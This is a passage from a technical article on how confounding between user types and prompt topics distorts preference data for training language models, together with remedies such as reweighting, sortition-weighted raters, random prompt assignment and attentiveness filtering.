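Reweighting also has demanding assumptions. Almost every prompt on a site like Arena is unique, so a developer can't count how often each type of user sends it. They have to estimate P(u | x) from broad categories or with a program that predicts a user's type from the prompt. The B users who ask medical questions must also have the same preferences as those who don't. This assumption failed in the earlier example of laypeople with a strong personal interest in medicine, where weighting by expertise gave 52 per cent when the true figure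 was about 30.

#### Why 55 per cent may still be the wrong figure

Even with perfect weights, the developer must still choose how to combine the types. The 55 per cent is an average of choice rates, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward difference of 0.20. If the developer averages the two types' rewards instead, the difference is (1.39 − 0.85)/2 = 0.27, which corresponds to a rate of 57 per cent. The figures differ because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, so averaging rates gives strong preferences less weight than averaging rewards does.

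Both methods rank any two responses in the same order when there are two equally weighted types, but their rankings may differ when there are three. Shirali and colleagues show this with an example in which three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
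| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons. A reward model trained on perfectly balanced choices would rank it first, even though only C likes it best, and only slightly.

To maximise the average reward, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the averages to label a new set of comparisons for DPO. This requires more training and storage, and each model is limited by its type's data. For example, a model trained on B's choices would have few medical prompts in its training data.

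Shirali and colleagues also propose a cheaper, approximate correction, which requires knowing that the same person made two comparisons but not who that person is. If random users judged the same pair of medical answers twice, 36.5 per cent would pick the technical one both times. If everyone had the same 55 per cent chance, only about 30 per cent would. The excess reveals how much people disagree. The correction uses the variance V of reward differences between users to predict the choice rate from the average reward difference d:

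predicted choice rate ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

Here σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. With d = 0.27 and V = 1.25, the formula gives 54.6 per cent, close to the true 55. Training can therefore fit the observed choices with an average reward difference near 0.27 instead of 0.20. But when people write their own prompts, they rarely judge the same pair twice, so the developer would have to estimate V from different prompts. The people who sent each prompt would still not represent everybody.

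### Balancing the raters

Some developers try to make preference data fairer by balancing who supplies it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses sortition, a method from citizens' assemblies that selects a panel by lottery, with quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

The researchers applied it to PRISM, with quotas for seven attributes, including age, education and religion, based on US adults. A "hard panel" used only the choices of 145 selected people, which reduced the training data from 57,750 comparisons to 5,737. A "soft panel" kept all 1,394 people and weighted each by their chance of selection. In both versions, the researchers divided each person's weight by their number of comparisons, so people who made more comparisons didn't count for more.

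They then trained versions of Llama with DPO and compared the models on 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on, and it ranked the models' answers. With the largest Llama model, the hard panel's version beat the one trained on all the data 62 per cent of the time, and the soft panel's version did so 52 per cent of the time.

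The difference between 62 and 52 per cent is hard to attribute to better representation. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training goal equals the average of the hard panel's goal over all possible panels, so the extra gain may come from the particular panel they drew or from the training schedule. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so training used each of the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for each comparison in the full dataset. When the researchers shortened the training of the models that had changed most, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. No person judged the answers. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US sample.

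For prompt-type confounding, the more important limitation is that the weights apply to raters and don't change the mix of conversations each rater chose to have. In the medical example, A and B already supply equal numbers of comparisons, so balancing leaves the pooled rates at 75 and 35 per cent. If A voted three times as often, the rates would be 78 and 42.5 per cent, and balancing would only return them to 75 and 35. Giving A and B equal influence on each subject would bring both rates to 55 per cent, but for that a developer needs quotas within each prompt type and has to find B users who will judge medical answers.

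### Giving people the same prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative sample of people as the gold standard. If 100 random users judged medical answers, about 50 would belong to each type, and the technical answer would win about 55 per cent of the time without reweighting. The estimate's standard error would be about 5 percentage points, versus about 8 for the reweighted data.

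When every type judges the same pair of responses, a developer can also recover the average reward. Suppose one A user and one B user judge each pair of medical answers. Both pick the technical answer 24 per cent of the time, both pick the plain one 14 per cent of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 62 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm of the odds that a unanimous choice is technical rather than plain is the sum of the two types' reward differences. Here it is the logarithm of 24/14, or 0.54, so the average reward difference is half of that, 0.27.

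Shirali and colleagues built a version of DPO on this idea and tested it with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained this way ranked 93.9 per cent of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, up from 89.6 per cent with ordinary training. For policies, the figure rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But the researchers could resample the simulated choices until all three types agreed. With real people, the method would discard every pair on which they disagreed, which is 62 per cent of the data in the medical example. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such data must also discard the disagreements if it is to find the best policy with unlimited data.

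#### Can people judge questions they would never ask?

Random assignment has a drawback that these calculations don't include. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. Someone with no interest in contract law may not care enough to read an answer about it, or may not notice that the answer is wrong. Cai and Li don't test this claim, since their experiments use a reward model in place of users, but it is plausible.

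In their formula for inattentive choices, someone with attentiveness η picks a response with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the probability that a fully attentive person would pick it. Suppose B users have an attentiveness of 0.5 when they judge answers to other people's medical questions. They then pick the technical answer 40 per cent of the time instead of 30. The measured gap between the types shrinks from 50 to 40 points, and the equal-weight rate rises from 55 to 60 per cent. People who don't understand an answer may also judge it by its length or confident tone, which would cause a bias that this formula doesn't cover.

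How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who weights people by what they ask has little use for people's judgements on prompts they would never send, but one who wants answers that suit anyone who might ask needs those judgements, even if they are noisier.

A mixed design, in which users mostly judge answers to their own prompts but are occasionally assigned someone else's, can reduce the problem. The table shows what happens in the medical example if 100 of 1,000 comparisons use assigned prompts. These figures are calculations, not experimental results.

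| Design | Medical comparisons from A | Medical comparisons from B | Effective sample size for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts only | 450 | 50 | 180 |
| A tenth assigned at random | 430 | 70 | 241 |
| A tenth assigned to fill gaps | 405 | 95 | 308 |

In the last row, all the assigned medical prompts go to B users and all the other assigned prompts go to A users. This produces 71 per cent more usable information on medical prompts than the original design from the same number of comparisons, but the developer must know people's types in advance. Community Alignment's preset opening prompts are a related compromise, since people could continue those conversations as they liked.

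A mixed design also lets researchers check whether the few B users who ask medical questions are typical of their type. They probably are if B users pick the technical answer about equally often on their own medical prompts and on assigned ones. If the rates differ, either those people are unusual or B users judge other people's questions differently. Showing some assigned pairs twice would help separate these explanations, because people who click at random often contradict themselves.

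The developer has to choose prompts carefully, because a random sample of past traffic contains mostly the requests of heavy users, and some prompts contain personal details that can't be shown to strangers. The developer also has to choose the responses, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately controlling the responses' features instead of accepting whatever the model produces. For instance, a developer could write two answers with the same medical content and vary only the amount of jargon. A user's choice between them would reveal more about their preference for jargon than a choice between answers that also differed in length and accuracy.

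### Asking people for their reasons

When a developer can't assign prompts, users' reasons for their choices may supply some of the missing information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for those reasons, or inferring their aims from demographics and past behaviour.

In the groups with no overlap, A asks only about coding and usually picks the shorter response, while B asks only for advice and usually picks the longer one. If A's users explain their choice by saying "I only needed the code", their reason is about the request, which supports the shared-preference account. A reason such as "I never read long answers" is about the users themselves and supports the fixed-preference account.

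This evidence is weaker than an actual choice on an advice prompt. People may not know why they preferred a response, or may give whichever reason is easiest to type. Someone who says they never read long answers may still want one about a serious illness. Writing reasons also takes time, so the people who provide them may differ from those who don't. A short menu would be quicker than a text box and easier to analyse, but it would limit people to reasons the developer had thought of.

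Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments gave the models each person's objective, so they didn't test stated reasons. Developers who have reliable information about people's objectives can also use adversarial training, which makes better use of limited overlap but can't create overlap where there is none. Inferring objectives from past prompts is riskier, because the inferred objectives again depend on the topics people ask about.

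### Filtering out careless users

Data from ordinary users also include careless clicks. To filter these out, Cai and Li estimate each person's attentiveness from how often they pick the stronger of two models. They start with an assumed distribution of attentiveness across users, estimate each person's level from their choices, adjust the distribution to fit those estimates, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much. The developer then trains only on data from people who seem attentive.

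In simulations, training only on comparisons from the most attentive 80 per cent of users, rather than on everyone's, raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points in four settings. Filtering made no difference when the same model wrote both responses, because attentive and careless users then pick each one equally often.

The method needs adjustment when users ask about different topics. Suppose everyone has an attentiveness of 0.8, and a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model's response 90 per cent of the time on coding but only 60 per cent on advice. Coding users then pick it 82 per cent of the time, and advice users 58 per cent. If the developer assumes a single rate of 75 per cent for both topics, they will estimate an attentiveness of 1 for the coding users, after capping, and 0.32 for the advice users. The filter would remove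 the advice users as careless, and a group that mostly asks for advice would lose its influence on training.

Cai and Li support their assumption of a single rate with estimates from three collections of prompts, in which the stronger model's win rate varied by no more than about 5 points either way. But these win rates are based on a reward model's judgements. Each collection also mixes many kinds of request, so the average win rates could be similar even if individual users' topics differed a great deal.

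Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic, which suits people who keep to one subject, such as PhD students who discuss their research. Each group then has its own rate of picking the stronger model's response. For people with mixed interests, a developer could calculate an expected rate from their prompts. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model's response 90 per cent of the time on coding prompts and 60 per cent on advice prompts, one who sends 80 per cent coding and 20 per cent advice should pick it 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent of the time.

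Either remedy requires a reliable rate for each topic. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could label a few tens of samples to estimate the overall rate. With 50 labels, an estimate of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so a developer would need more labels for topics where the two models are close.

Removing careless users doesn't correct for differences in what the remaining users asked. A developer who wants each type to have equal influence would still have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

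### What to do about a gap between groups

An analyst who finds that two groups choose differently could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the gap. A forecast of next month's choices can use the overall rates as they are. A decision about how to answer a particular prompt needs a comparison on similar prompts.
2. Find out how the comparisons arose. Check who wrote the prompts, which models answered, what instructions people had, how often the product requested a vote and how many votes came from each person.
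3. Sort the prompts into types, and list each group's share of prompts and choice rate for every type. Use Kitagawa's formula to divide the gap, but report the separate rates too, since opposite differences can cancel.
4. Calculate 4s(1 − s) × N for each type, where s is one group's share of the N comparisons. If the result is 100, the difference between the groups' rates has a standard error of up to 10 points. If it is close to zero, report that the data can't answer the question for that type.
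5. Split the largest types into narrower ones and repeat the calculation. If the preference difference keeps shrinking, much of it probably came from different prompts within the broad types.
6. Ask random members of both groups to judge the same prompts and responses. With one judgement per person, about 400 people from each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Include some familiar topics, and show a few pairs twice to measure careless answers.
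7. If the gap disappears on shared prompts, adjust answers to the type of request and treat the groups alike. If it remains, either tailor answers to each group or choose one policy for everybody, and publish the weights that the policy gives to each group.
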